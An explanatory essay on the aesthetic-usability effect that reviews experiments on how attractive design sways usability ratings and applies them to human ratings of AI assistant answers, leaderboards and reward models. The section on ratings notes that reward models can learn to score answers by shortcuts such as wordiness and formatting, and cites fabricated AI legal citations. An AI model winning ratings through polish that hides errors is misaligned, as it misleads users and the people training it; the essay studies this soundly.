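# The aesthetic-usability effect and AI assistants: when good presentation helps users and when it hides faults

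## What presentation can do to a rating

The aesthetic-usability effect is people's tendency to judge an attractive interface easier to use than an unattractive one that works the same way. Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura, two researchers at Hitachi, first studied it in 1995 with screen layouts for cash machines. Consumer researchers study something similar in shops, where packaging may change what buyers think of a product. Whether presentation affects judgment also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people rate large numbers of their answers, and developers use the ratings to compare models and train new ones.

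A student might ask an assistant how to apply for a travel grant and get one plain paragraph covering who may apply, which four documents to send, where to send them, and a closing date of 14 March. The real closing date is 7 March. A second student might get the same content, including the wrong date, as a well-laid-out page with a heading, numbered steps, a checklist of the four documents, and the date in a coloured box near the top. If students rate the page higher than the paragraph, what would that show?

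We can learn very little from the rating until we know what it was for and what the students did with the answer. The page may have helped them put the application together. It may also have led them to trust facts that were no better than those in the paragraph, or to overlook the wrong date. An assistant's developer would want to respond to these possibilities quite differently, but can't distinguish them from a single score.

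### Presentation and usability

Presentation is how a product or an answer looks, reads and is laid out, as distinct from what the product does or what information the answer contains. Some parts of an AI answer's presentation are easy to count. When Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, adjusts its rankings for style, it counts an answer's length, headings, bold passages and lists. Tone and smoothness of wording are also part of presentation but are harder to count. Length is hard to classify because a longer answer often contains more information as well as looking more thorough.

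The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context (quoted in Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*). Effectiveness and efficiency describe performance, while satisfaction describes a feeling, so it helps to separate actual usability from perceived usability. Actual usability is how quickly and accurately people complete tasks with a system, which researchers measure by timing them and counting their errors. Perceived usability is how easy people say the system is to use. For the grant answer, researchers would measure actual usability by how long the student took to assemble the application and how many documents were missing from it.

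### How ratings rank and train assistants

An AI rating is a person's score for an AI answer, or their choice between two answers, used to rank or train models. Scores usually run from 1 to 5 or measure agreement with a statement. Choices are simpler to collect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how Arena collects them. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and presses one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

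Choosing the better of two answers requires only a comparison, but a voter who clicks "both are bad" must judge them against a standard of their own. Chen and colleagues describe this with a small model in which each answer has a perceived quality and the voter has a threshold. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the voter rejects both; otherwise the voter picks the one with the higher perceived quality. Perceived quality depends on the answer, the task, and how closely the voter examines the answer. Presentation can therefore affect a rating both by making an answer seem better and by changing how hard the voter looks for faults.

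To turn votes into a ranking, Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess. Each model gets a score r, and the probability that voters prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The method finds the scores that best fit the votes.

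Developers often use the same equation in training, where the scores belong to single answers and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to assign them. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers show the reward model many pairs of answers where a person preferred one, and adjust it so that the preferred answers get higher scores than the rejected ones. They can then train an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that only differences between scores are meaningful, because the training data contain only comparisons, so a score is a stand-in for human preference and not an absolute measure of worth.

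Layout could affect such a score. Suppose 60% of raters choose the grant page over the grant paragraph. The equation then gives the page a lead of about 0.4, although the two contain the same facts, and the votes don't show that the lead comes from layout. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a choice between two answers as resting on many attributes, such as factual accuracy, logical coherence, politeness and length, each with its own weight in that comparison. The developer sees only "A" or "B", not the rater's weights. A reward model can therefore learn to score answers by shortcuts, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, name wordiness and formatting as the typical ones.

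These votes matter commercially. According to Arena's *How It Works*, Arena shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers and tests models before their release. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's paid evaluations for AI labs and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, which also relies on side-by-side choices and the Bradley–Terry model. It corrects for response length, formatting and loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

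### Presentation benefit, rating inflation and masking

Better presentation can have three quite different outcomes, and much of the confusion about polished answers comes from running them together.

A presentation benefit is an improvement in what the user gets, caused by presentation. It may be an improvement in speed, accuracy or understanding, or in enjoyment where enjoyment is the aim. If the student with the checklist sends all four documents and the student with the paragraph overlooks one, the layout has helped, and a higher score for usefulness would be fair. But someone has to compare the two applications to establish the benefit, because the score alone can't.

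Rating inflation occurs when a change in presentation raises the rating of an attribute it did not improve. If the students are rating the answer's accuracy, any lead for the page is inflation, since every fact on the page is also in the paragraph. If they are rating how easy the answer was to follow, the same lead may be deserved. Whether a rise counts as inflation therefore depends on the question the rater was answering. This makes overall scores and A-or-B votes hard to interpret, because a vote for the page could mean that the rater found it easier to use, mistakenly believed its facts were better, or both.

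Masking occurs when a fault lowers ratings less in a good presentation than in a plain one. Detecting it requires two more versions of the grant answer, a paragraph and a page that both give the correct date. Suppose students score accuracy out of ten, and the paragraph gets 7 with the right date and 4 with the wrong one, while the page gets 8 and 7. The error lowers the paragraph's score by three points and the page's by only one. The masking effect is the difference between those two drops, which here is two points.

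Inflation can happen without masking. If the faulty page had scored 5 instead of 7, the layout would have added one point to both the sound and the faulty answer, and the error would still have lowered the rating by three points. Such equal inflation is a nuisance in training, but the ratings would still separate right dates from wrong ones as clearly as before. Masking does more damage because it shrinks the difference in ratings from which a reward model could learn that wrong dates are bad.

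Good presentation can also expose a fault. A date in a coloured box is easier to find, and so easier to check against the funder's website, than a date in the middle of a paragraph. If more students catch the error on the page, it will lower the page's rating more than the paragraph's, which is the opposite of masking. An experiment is needed to find out which effect occurs.

All three outcomes can also occur together. The student with the page finds the steps quickly and gathers all four documents, which is a presentation benefit. The student then rates the answer's accuracy higher than that of the plain version, which is inflation, partly because the neat box gave no reason to doubt the date, which is masking. Because the date is wrong, the student submits a complete and orderly application a week late.

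### What a rater can check, and when

One reason people rate accuracy by appearance is that they often have nothing else to go on when the rating is due. Economists developed terms for this problem half a century ago.

In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided goods by when buyers can judge them. A search good has qualities that consumers can determine before purchase, while an experience good has qualities that they cannot (Leahy, 2005, *Search And Experience Goods*). Nakayama, Sutcliffe and Wan (2010), in *Has the web transformed experience goods into search goods?*, class glassware and cameras as search goods, and cars and air conditioning systems as experience goods, because buyers learn their quality only by using them for a while. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal even after purchase. For example,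 someone who takes vitamins for a year and stays well still cannot tell whether they did anything.

Later economists have used "credence good" in two senses, and both fit AI answers. In the first sense described by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, the buyer knows what he wants but can't easily tell, even afterwards, whether he got it, as with organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna. In the second, the buyer can see how things turned out but not whether he got what he needed. A driver whose car runs again after a repair can't tell whether the mechanic replaced more parts than necessary. Similarly, a user who fixes a problem by reinstalling an operating system on an assistant's advice may not know that changing one setting would have been enough.

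Few goods fall neatly into one class. Some studies treat jewellery as a search good and others as an experience good, and Nakayama and colleagues quote the view that most products lie between the extremes. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) suggests applying the labels to a product's attributes instead of to the whole product. An AI answer can then have qualities of all three kinds, if we read "before purchase" as "before relying on the answer".

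Layout is a search quality, because the student sees at a glance whether the answer has headings and steps. Usefulness is mostly an experience quality, since the student has to follow the steps to find out whether they work. Factual accuracy varies more. The closing date is easy to check on the funder's website, and a student who doesn't check it will learn the truth when the funder rejects the application. But a person who follows a slightly wrong account of tenancy law may settle a dispute on poor terms and never know it, so for that person the answer's accuracy is a credence quality.

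The reader's knowledge matters too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case the credence problem may disappear. Similarly, a housing lawyer could check the tenancy answer in a minute.

The wording of an answer can make accuracy look more checkable than it is. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline without showing the notice. The phrase sounds like evidence, but the reader cannot inspect it. The paper also cites *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted AI-generated citations to judicial decisions that did not exist. Those lawyers were trained to check citations but had not done so, and lay readers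 are less able to check. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, a study of how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe a minority who compare answers from several models and some who ask an online community about the advice before acting. They also describe people who act on its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone alone.

The problem is worse when people rate answers than when they use them. An Arena visitor can vote as soon as the two answers appear, without trying either one. The visitor can see the layout but has to predict how useful each answer will be, and often has to guess whether it is accurate. Some professional studies have a similar problem. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used agreement scales, which record an impression, to judge whether AI answers were factually correct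 and complete. They recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and checking each one.

### Five routes from presentation to rating

Psychologists, designers and economists have proposed several ways in which presentation might raise a rating.

- A general good impression, or one striking trait, may colour judgments of separate traits, which psychologists call the halo effect.
- Good design may improve performance, so that people work faster or make fewer mistakes and their ratings reflect it.
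- People may treat appearance as evidence of hidden quality, an inference that is only as good as the cue validity of the feature, meaning how strongly it goes together with the quality in question.
- Presentation may change the experience itself, as in Fernqvist and Ekelund Axelson (2014), a review of food research in which expectations from labels that eaters cannot verify affect how the food tastes to them.
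- Text that is easy to take in may seem truer for that reason alone, through what psychologists call processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information.

The routes overlap. Elangovan and colleagues, for instance, treat mistaking fluent writing for true writing as a case of the halo effect, though a sentence could seem true because it was easy to read, without the reader forming any general impression of the answer. The routes also have different implications for the student with the grant page. Better performance is by definition a benefit of presentation. A halo, or a feeling of ease, would inflate the accuracy score. Inference from appearance is harder to classify, because if careful assistants usually produce tidy pages, it is reasonable to trust a tidy page, even though the date on this one is wrong.

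## Why attractive interfaces are judged easier to use

The first study of the aesthetic-usability effect, *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability* (Kurosu and Kashimura, 1995), used pictures of cash machines instead of working ones. The reason was commercial. People buy a product before they have used it, so a machine that is easy to use may not sell unless it also looks easy to use. Kurosu and Kashimura wanted to know what makes a machine look that way.

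In one study, 26 people, most of them designers or engineers, each arranged the same set of on-screen parts in whatever way seemed best. The parts included ten number keys, a yen key, a cancel key, a main display and a small figure of a lady. Then 252 students scored all 26 layouts from 1 to 10 for beauty and for how easy they looked to use.

Across the layouts, the two scores had a correlation of 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no tendency to rise or fall together. Squaring the correlation shows that about a third of the variation in one score goes along with variation in the other.

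The researchers also asked interface designers what rules they followed to make a screen easy to operate, and checked the layouts against seven of those rules. One was to put the main display at the top left, where users look first. Another was to keep the cancel key far from the number keys, to prevent accidental presses. Six of the seven rules had little or no relation to apparent ease. The exception was the arrangement of the number keys, which had an association of 0.73 with apparent ease. That figure comes from a measure for categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.59 for beauty. Kurosu and Kashimura treated the rules as a measure of "inherent usability", but the rules were only designers' beliefs. Nobody timed people using the machine, so we can't tell whether the layouts that looked easy to use actually were.

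In *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, Tractinsky (1997) expected the link between beauty and apparent ease of use to be weaker in Israel than in Japan, based on an impression that Israelis cared less about aesthetics. But when 104 engineering students scored Hebrew versions of the 26 layouts, the correlation was 0.92, higher than in Japan. Part of the increase may come from the wider spread of scores in Israel, since a wider spread usually produces a higher correlation. Average beauty scores ran from 3.5 to 8.5 in Israel but only from 5.2 to 6.8 in Japan.

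The method may also have inflated this figure. The students gave both scores while looking at the same picture, so some may have repeated their first answer. In a second experiment, 81 students therefore scored every layout on one quality before starting on the other. In a third, 108 students did the same at their own computers, with the layouts in random order. The results were similar. Tractinsky still thought it too early to rule out an effect of the method, because none of the experiments had included a quality that should be unrelated to beauty.

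### The cash machine that students could use

We would expect people to judge a machine by its looks when they have nothing else to judge by. In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) built a working simulation to test whether looks still mattered after people had used the machine.

The participants, 132 industrial engineering students, first scored nine of the earlier layouts for beauty, ease of use and the amount of information on the screen. The researchers then put each student in a high, medium or low beauty group and chose a layout based on that student's own scores, so each student in the high group used the layout he or she had scored as most beautiful. The researchers dropped eight students whose scores for their most and least beautiful layouts differed by three points or less, which left 124.

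After some practice, the students using interfaces at each level of beauty were randomly assigned a machine that worked well or one that worked poorly. The poor machine delayed each task by an average of nine seconds. Some of its buttons did nothing at the first press, and on one task it blocked a shortcut. The three levels of beauty and two of usability made six groups of about 20 students. All the students were told to work as quickly as possible on the same 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash or checking a balance, and then scored the machine again.

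The faults slowed students down, but the machine's attractiveness did not affect their speed. Students took 23.5 seconds per task on the good machine and 37.5 on the poor one, a difference of more than two and a half minutes over the whole session.

The correlation between beauty and ease of use was 0.66 before the students used the machine and 0.71 afterwards. Students with more beautiful layouts also gave their machines higher scores for ease of use. But students whose machines had delays and unresponsive buttons did not give them significantly lower scores than the others. The researchers found this even more striking because engineering students should be unusually good at distinguishing how a machine looks from how it behaves.

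### How much the experiment establishes

The way students got their layouts complicates the result, because someone who found a layout beautiful usually also expected it to be easy to use. The groups therefore differed before anyone had touched the machine. Expected ease averaged 7.6 and 6.9 in the two high-beauty groups, against 4.0 and 3.2 in the two low-beauty groups. The researchers treated expected ease as a covariate, estimating how the groups would have differed if everyone had started with the same expectation. Beauty still had a significant effect on rated ease after this adjustment.

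The adjustment for expected ease could make the effect look too large or too small. The researchers measured expected ease with a single question, and adjusting for an imprecise measure leaves some of the original difference in place. But if beauty created the expectation, the adjustment removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. It's hard to say which error is larger, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

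Choosing layouts by their scores may also explain why, after use, beauty scores fell in the high group and rose in the other two. This would be regression to the mean. A student's highest score out of nine is probably a little higher than the student's settled opinion, and the lowest a little lower, so a second score will tend to move back towards the middle. Tractinsky and colleagues suggest instead that people grew fonder of layouts they had to work with, but this doesn't explain the fall.

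The beautiful layouts may really have been easier to use. Monk and Lelos (2007) raise this objection in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product*, because the layouts arranged the keys differently, and arrangement can affect both looks and ease of use. The equal completion times are evidence against it, though a layout might take less effort without being faster.

The lack of a significant effect from the faults also calls for caution. The faults may still have had a real effect that the study failed to detect, particularly with only 124 people in six groups. Each student also used only one machine and had no faster one to compare it with. Some may have thought the delays were normal for a cash machine, or that a button failed because they had pressed it carelessly.

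The experiment is evidence that beauty raises ratings of ease, but it does not by itself establish that beauty masks faults, a stronger conclusion that designers often draw from this research. According to Laws of UX's *Aesthetic-Usability Effect*, a popular reference page, attractive design can mask usability problems and keep testers from discovering them. If the experiment had shown this, faults would have lowered the scores of beautiful machines less than those of ugly ones. The averages weakly fit this pattern, since scores fell slightly on the faulty machine in the medium- and low-beauty groups but not in the high-beauty group. However, the statistical test for such a difference, called an interaction, was far from significant.

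Monk and Lelos tested more cleanly whether beauty alone can raise those ratings. They bought a pair of can openers in each of four models and used paint to make one of each pair more attractive than the other, mostly metallic red for the attractive version and blotchy pea green for the ugly one. Twenty students each tried either the attractive set or the ugly set on empty tins. On a five-point scale for ease of use, they rated the attractive openers 3.13 on average and the ugly ones 2.53.

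Among 32 people over 60 who rated the can openers for both looks and ease of use, the difference in rated ease between the more and less attractive openers was only 0.11 points and not significant. Another 32 older people rated only ease, so a question about looks could not have influenced them. They rated the attractive openers 0.28 points higher, a significant difference. Paint doesn't help a can opener cut, so this difference reflects a modest inflation of the ratings.

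Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) found a similar result with 60 adolescents and two simulated mobile phones that worked identically. The adolescents rated the attractive phone as more usable and also performed better with it, so part of its higher rating may have been deserved.

### Stereotype, halo or mood

To explain why beauty might affect judgments of ease, Tractinsky and colleagues turned to research on how people judge one another. In "What is beautiful is good" (1972), Karen Dion and colleagues found that people expect attractive strangers to have more desirable personalities. Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) note that people also expect them to be more competent and more successful at work. Three explanations for why attractive cash machines seem easier to use come from this work and from research on shopping.

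The first possible explanation is a stereotype, a general belief that whoever designed the visible parts well also took care over the rest. A person could hold this belief without liking the product. If a stereotype is responsible, the effect should depend on what people believe about designers, so it should be weaker among people who have used many beautiful products that work badly. It should also affect only the qualities that the belief covers.

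The second explanation is the halo effect, which would begin early because beauty is the first thing people notice about a person or an interface. The effect should therefore be weaker if people use a plain version of the machine first and see the attractive design only at the end, since the halo would have less chance to influence their experience of using it. A stereotype could still affect their answer.

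The third explanation is that an attractive screen puts people in a good mood, which makes them judge the whole system more kindly. *What Causes the Dependency between Perceived Aesthetics and Perceived Usability?* (Schrepp, Otten and colleagues, 2020) describes a more detailed version by the design researcher Don Norman, in which people in a good mood solve problems more flexibly and so find the same obstacle less serious. If mood is responsible, giving people a small gift before the test should also raise their ratings of an ugly system, and beauty should not affect the ratings of people whose mood it doesn't change.

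The 2000 experiment can't separate these explanations, as the paper acknowledges, because it recorded only the final ratings. *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty* (Hassenzahl and Monk, 2010) later measured people's overall opinion of each product, which it calls goodness, as well as its beauty and usability. Goodness accounted for the entire correlation between the other two. People seem to have gone from "it's beautiful" to "it's good", and from there to "it must be easy to use". This fits a general good impression better than a specific belief that beautiful things are easy to use. But a correlation can't prove the order of the steps, and the people in most such studies have barely used the products.

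Schrepp and colleagues propose instead that visual clarity makes a screen both more attractive and easier to use. A visually clear page has few elements and arranges them in good order. They asked 425 people to score screenshots from a set of 30 German websites. Ratings of beauty and ease of use had a correlation of 0.44, which fell to 0.14 when the researchers held clarity constant. If they are right, much of the link is reasonable, because a tidy page often is easier to use. However, the evidence is limited because nobody used the websites, and one of the two questions about clarity asked whether the information was clearly arranged, which is close to asking about usability. Clarity also can't explain the results for the painted can openers.

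### Experiments in which looks made no difference

The size of the link also varies widely between studies, as Hassenzahl and Monk found when they reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and perceived usability from 15 papers. They suspected that inconsistent methods were the cause, since researchers had often chosen products unsystematically and had rarely tested whether a result would hold for other products. They concluded that the field had overplayed the relationship.

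In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) varied beauty and usability separately in an online clothing shop. Eighty people each looked for particular items in one of four versions, which were either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. They rated the shop before and after using it, and its beauty did not affect how usable they thought it was either time. In *Is beautiful usable?*, Bargas-Avila (2012), one of the researchers, attributes this to people's ability to tell whether a shop was usable however nice it looked.

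People who had struggled with a hard-to-use online shop rated it less beautiful afterwards, and the researchers traced this to frustration. This gives some support to the idea that mood links the two judgments, although here usability influenced the judgment of beauty rather than the reverse.

Grishin and Gillan (2019), in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, followed people for longer. They built four versions of a website for patients of an imaginary medical practice, and each of 117 people used one version on four consecutive days. Each day, participants looked up a blood glucose result, found out how much a patient owed and booked an appointment. After each task they filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. People rated the easier versions as more usable, but the attractive design had no detectable effect.

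Even so, on the first day, most of the correlations between people's ratings of looks and usability within each version were positive, and some were as high as 0.55. Grishin and Gillan suggest that some people give everything high scores and others give everything low scores. Such habits would produce a correlation even if beauty didn't influence anyone's judgment of usability.

*Visual aesthetics and user experience* (Sauer and Sonderegger, 2022) reports a similar result. In the study, 110 people visited a laboratory once a week for seven weeks to operate a coffee machine. For half of them, the researchers had covered the machine in an unattractive pattern. The pattern had no effect on perceived usability, even in the first week, yet ratings of attractiveness and usability correlated at between 0.32 and 0.50 every week.

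This casts some doubt on the correlation of 0.71 from the cash machines, which also came from comparing people who had each rated a single machine. Tractinsky and colleagues had tried to rule out rating habits by also asking about the amount of information on the screen, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the other two. But a large amount of information is neither good nor bad, so a generous rater has no reason to score it highly. Rating habits can't so easily explain why the groups with more beautiful layouts gave higher scores for ease, so that difference is still the better evidence for the effect.

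In *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, Thielsch et al. (2015) compared how usable websites seemed at first sight with how usable they seemed after use. They showed 57 students screenshots of ten websites for a twentieth of a second, half a second or ten seconds, and asked how usable each site was. Later the students searched each working site for a particular piece of information and rated the site's usability again. The researchers averaged the ratings for each website, which largely cancelled out individual rating habits.

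Usability ratings from the screenshots had correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 with beauty, but only 0.13 to 0.25 with the usability ratings students gave after using the sites. After use, the correlation between usability and beauty was about 0.05. The later ratings closely followed performance, with higher scores for sites where students had found the answer quickly. Ten websites are too few for precise figures, but the drop in correlation with beauty is very large. Ratings made after ten seconds were no better at predicting how quickly students would find the answer than those made after a shorter look.

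### What weakens the effect

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in several ways that should affect the outcome. One is how far apart the attractive and unattractive versions were in looks. The table gives the gap between their average ratings for looks as a share of the full scale, using figures that Grishin and Gillan report for the online shop.

| Experiment | Product | Gap in looks | Did better looks raise rated ease? |
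|---|---|---|---|
| Tractinsky and colleagues | Cash machine | 69% | Yes |
| Monk and Lelos, students | Can openers | 39% | Yes |
| Tuch and colleagues | Online shop | 35% | No |
| Grishin and Gillan | Patient website | 30% | No |
| Monk and Lelos, older people | Can openers | 14% | In one of two experiments |

The cash machines had by far the largest gap, partly because the researchers gave students the layouts they personally liked most or least. On the patient website, the "attractive" design scored only 5.3 out of 10 for looks. Ratings of ease may change only when a design is very attractive or very ugly. But the painted openers produced an effect with a gap not much larger than the online shop's, so this can't be the whole explanation.

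Another difference is how much direct evidence of usability people had. Several minutes of hunting for a jacket in a badly organised shop gives someone far more evidence than a screenshot, which gives almost none. The effect should be weakest when faults are serious enough to cause frustration, and Tuch and colleagues chose a strong usability manipulation. Similarly, Sauer and Sonderegger argue that a coffee machine's usability is easier to judge directly than a phone's because it has fewer functions, so buyers have less need to rely on its looks.

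Sauer and Sonderegger also describe an earlier two-week study in which an attractive design made mobile phones seem easier to use, but this benefit faded over time. Their own coffee machine study and the patient website study can't confirm this, because neither found a benefit that could fade.

The cash machine that worked poorly made tasks about 60% longer, and students must have noticed the waiting, but their ratings hardly changed. Apparently, users have to recognise a fault as the product's as well as feel it. Recognising it is harder for someone who has never seen the product work properly.

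### Faults that users never feel

Users notice some of an AI assistant's faults at once, such as a slow response or a program that crashes. The experiments suggest that presentation will affect ratings of these faults less once people have used the answer. But a false statement causes no delay or frustration. A student who reads that a grant closes on 14 March finds the date just as quickly when it is wrong, and may feel that the task is done.

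On the patient website, people clicked a button marked "Task Complete" when they thought they had finished a task, and the software moved them on without showing whether their answer was right. Over the four days, people gave up less often but finished with a wrong answer more often, and their ratings of the website's usability rose. Grishin and Gillan conclude that the ratings reflected whether people believed they had succeeded.

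The same thing could happen when people rate AI answers. A person who votes after a quick read is in much the same position as the students with the screenshots, whose ratings were closely related to beauty but hardly at all to later experience. When accuracy is a credence quality, meaning that users can't judge it even after using the answer, experience won't correct the first impression.

The comparison has limits because these experiments measured whether beauty raises ratings of ease, and it may not raise ratings of accuracy in the same way. Research on people suggests that attractiveness improves some judgments more than others. Tractinsky and colleagues cite a review by Alice Eagly and colleagues, which found that good looks strongly raise expectations of social competence, raise expectations of intellectual competence less, and don't affect expectations of integrity. An attractive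 answer might therefore seem easier to follow without seeming much more truthful.

An invisible fault does not automatically lead to masking. On the patient website, people overlooked their mistakes, yet the more attractive design did not raise their usability ratings. If nobody notices a wrong date in either the plain paragraph or the well-designed page, the error lowers neither rating, so there is nothing to mask. Masking is possible only when at least some readers of the plain version would catch the mistake. It is therefore most likely with errors that a reader can find with a little effort, such as the wrong closing date, if a neat page makes that effort seem unnecessary.

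## When attractive design improves performance

People who rate an attractive machine as easier to use may be right. If its looks help them finish sooner or make fewer mistakes, that is a presentation benefit, and at least part of the higher rating is justified. Attractive design did not make anyone faster in the cash machine experiment, but researchers have measured performance in dozens of other studies, with mixed results.

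### Why looks might help or hinder

*Visual Aesthetics and Performance* (Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways an attractive interface might help, through mood, motivation and attention. If people in a good mood think more flexibly, as Don Norman proposed, an attractive screen should help most with creative work and problem solving, although any lift in mood may be slight or brief. People may also feel more at ease with a device they like and put more effort into using it. Finally, attractive screens tend to be simple and coherent, which may let people find things faster, though that benefit may come from the simplicity and coherence rather than the beauty.

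Attractive design could also distract users, which is why some early researchers objected to attractive software at work. Sonderegger and Sauer, in *The influence of design aesthetics in usability testing*, suggest that people may linger over something beautiful to prolong the pleasure. This would slow them down without necessarily causing mistakes, so studies need to measure speed and accuracy separately.

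*Juicy Interactive Visualization* (2026) covers a related case, charts that give deliberately excessive feedback when people interact with them. In one of its studies, 47 people averaged 2.83 out of 3 on tasks with this feedback and 2.70 without it. The extra feedback evidently didn't make them less accurate, though it may have slowed them down.

### Gains when the task is hard

In 2009, Moshagen, Musch and Göritz asked 257 volunteers to look up information on a health website. Each volunteer used one of four versions, which were either attractive or unattractive and either easy or hard to use. People finished their tasks faster with the attractive design when the site was hard to use, but the design made no difference when the site was easy to use.

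Irene Reppa and Siné McDougall found something similar with computer icons. According to PsyPost's *Study finds visually pleasing computer graphics enhance user performance* (2015), people had to find icons they had memorised, and appealing icons helped more as the task got harder. Both results make sense if looks help only people who have room to improve, because someone who already finds the right link at once can't find it much faster.

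This might also explain why beauty didn't help even on the faulty cash machines, since effort and attention can't shorten a built-in delay. But the pattern may not be reliable. *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance* (Thielsch, Haines and Flacke, 2019) notes that a later experiment by Minge and Thüring did not find it.

If the health website result is right, masking is harder to identify. Suppose people had rated all four versions, and poor usability had lowered the attractive site's rating less than the unattractive one's. That would count as masking, but part of the difference would be justified, because poor usability slowed users of the attractive site less. Researchers who look only at ratings can't tell whether people overlooked a fault or were less harmed by it.

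### Two phones that worked the same way

Sonderegger and Sauer found the largest gains in an experiment with simulated phones. They tested 60 pupils at a Swiss school, whose average age was 14. One phone looked like an ordinary shop model, while the other had a casing in clashing colours. Each pupil used one of the two phones to send a prepared text message and to change a setting to hide the caller's number.

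Pupils with the attractive phone took 147.7 seconds and made 2.0 errors on average, while those with the ugly phone took 198.5 seconds and made 4.8 errors. Both groups took about three seconds per click, so the pupils with the attractive phone saved time by choosing the wrong menu less often, not by clicking faster.

Sonderegger and Sauer think that the attractive phone motivated the pupils, but they did not measure motivation. In their earlier, similar experiment, people took longer with the more attractive phone. They suggest that people try harder with a beautiful device in a work-like setting such as a school and linger over it in a leisure setting. This is plausible, but the earlier participants were adults, so age may explain the difference instead. The attractive phone may also have helped because it looked more familiar, although nothing the pupils said afterwards suggested this.

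On a questionnaire after the tasks, pupils rated the attractive phone's usability 6.13 out of 7 and the ugly phone's 5.19. Some of the statements were about finishing tasks quickly and recovering easily from mistakes, and the pupils with the attractive phone had good reason to agree with these more strongly. But the researchers had also asked a general question about usability before and after the tasks. The attractive phone was rated higher even before anyone had used it, and using the phones did not significantly change the gap. Better performance can't have created that initial lead, though it may have helped to sustain it.

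### Experiments without a clear gain

Thielsch, Haines and Flacke gave 331 German-speaking adults three kinds of task. Each participant saw either an attractive or an unattractive version of the same medical website. They read a text about a language disorder and answered questions on it, thought of ways to distract a nervous hospital patient, and then decided from a speech sample which of two disorders a patient had.

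The researchers found no significant effect on accuracy or speed in any of the tasks. People who used the attractive site scored 6.20 out of 8 on the reading questions, against 5.95 for the others. In the creative task, where the mood theory predicts the clearest benefit, they came up with slightly fewer ideas, 4.00 against 4.44. It also made no difference whether the instructions presented the tasks as a chance to learn or as a competition.

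But the experiment gave the design few opportunities to help. The text sat in the middle of the page with the questions underneath, so participants didn't have to navigate the site. They also spent only ten to twenty minutes on it, and the researchers suggest that an ugly program might do more damage to someone who has to use it eight hours a day.

In *Smartphone app aesthetics influence users' experience and performance*, Perrig, Ueffing and colleagues (2023) report a more positive result, but their evidence is weak. They built two versions of an app for an imaginary event agency. The attractive one used blue and grey, a single font and a symmetrical layout, and the other used six colours, three fonts and as little symmetry as possible. The 281 participants each explored one version on their own phone and then answered six questions about the agency, such as when it started in business.

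People who had used the attractive app answered 5.26 questions correctly on average, against 4.95 for the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their times were nearly the same. Perrig and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from their own data and found a significant difference in scores in 45% of them, which they cite as support for a real effect. This adds no new evidence, because a result that narrowly misses the threshold will pass it in nearly half of such samples anyway. A real difference is still possible, since the questions were easy enough that most people got nearly all of them right, which left little room for the attractive app to raise scores.

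Its usability rating was 80 out of 100, compared with 61. Across all participants, those who answered more questions correctly tended to rate the app as more usable, but the correlation was only 0.23.

### The average effect

Researchers need a common unit to combine the results of such different experiments. They usually use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, adjusted slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

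The 2019 meta-analysis by Thielsch and colleagues pooled 25 studies with 3,025 people and found that attractive interfaces improved performance by a very small amount (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). At this effect size, a random user of the attractive version would outperform a random user of the unattractive version about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The effect was 0.17 for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. The effect on speed was not significant, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

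We can use the same unit to compare gains in ratings with gains in performance, based on the averages and spreads from three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Gain in rated usability | Gain in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated phones | 1.3 | 0.7 (speed) |
| Medical website | 0.5 | 0.2 (reading questions), not significant |
| Smartphone app | 0.9 | 0.2 (questions about the agency), not significant |

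The comparison is rough, because a given gain in performance need not warrant an equal gain in rating. Still, ratings of the website and the app rose a good deal while users' performance hardly changed, so better performance probably explains little of the rise.

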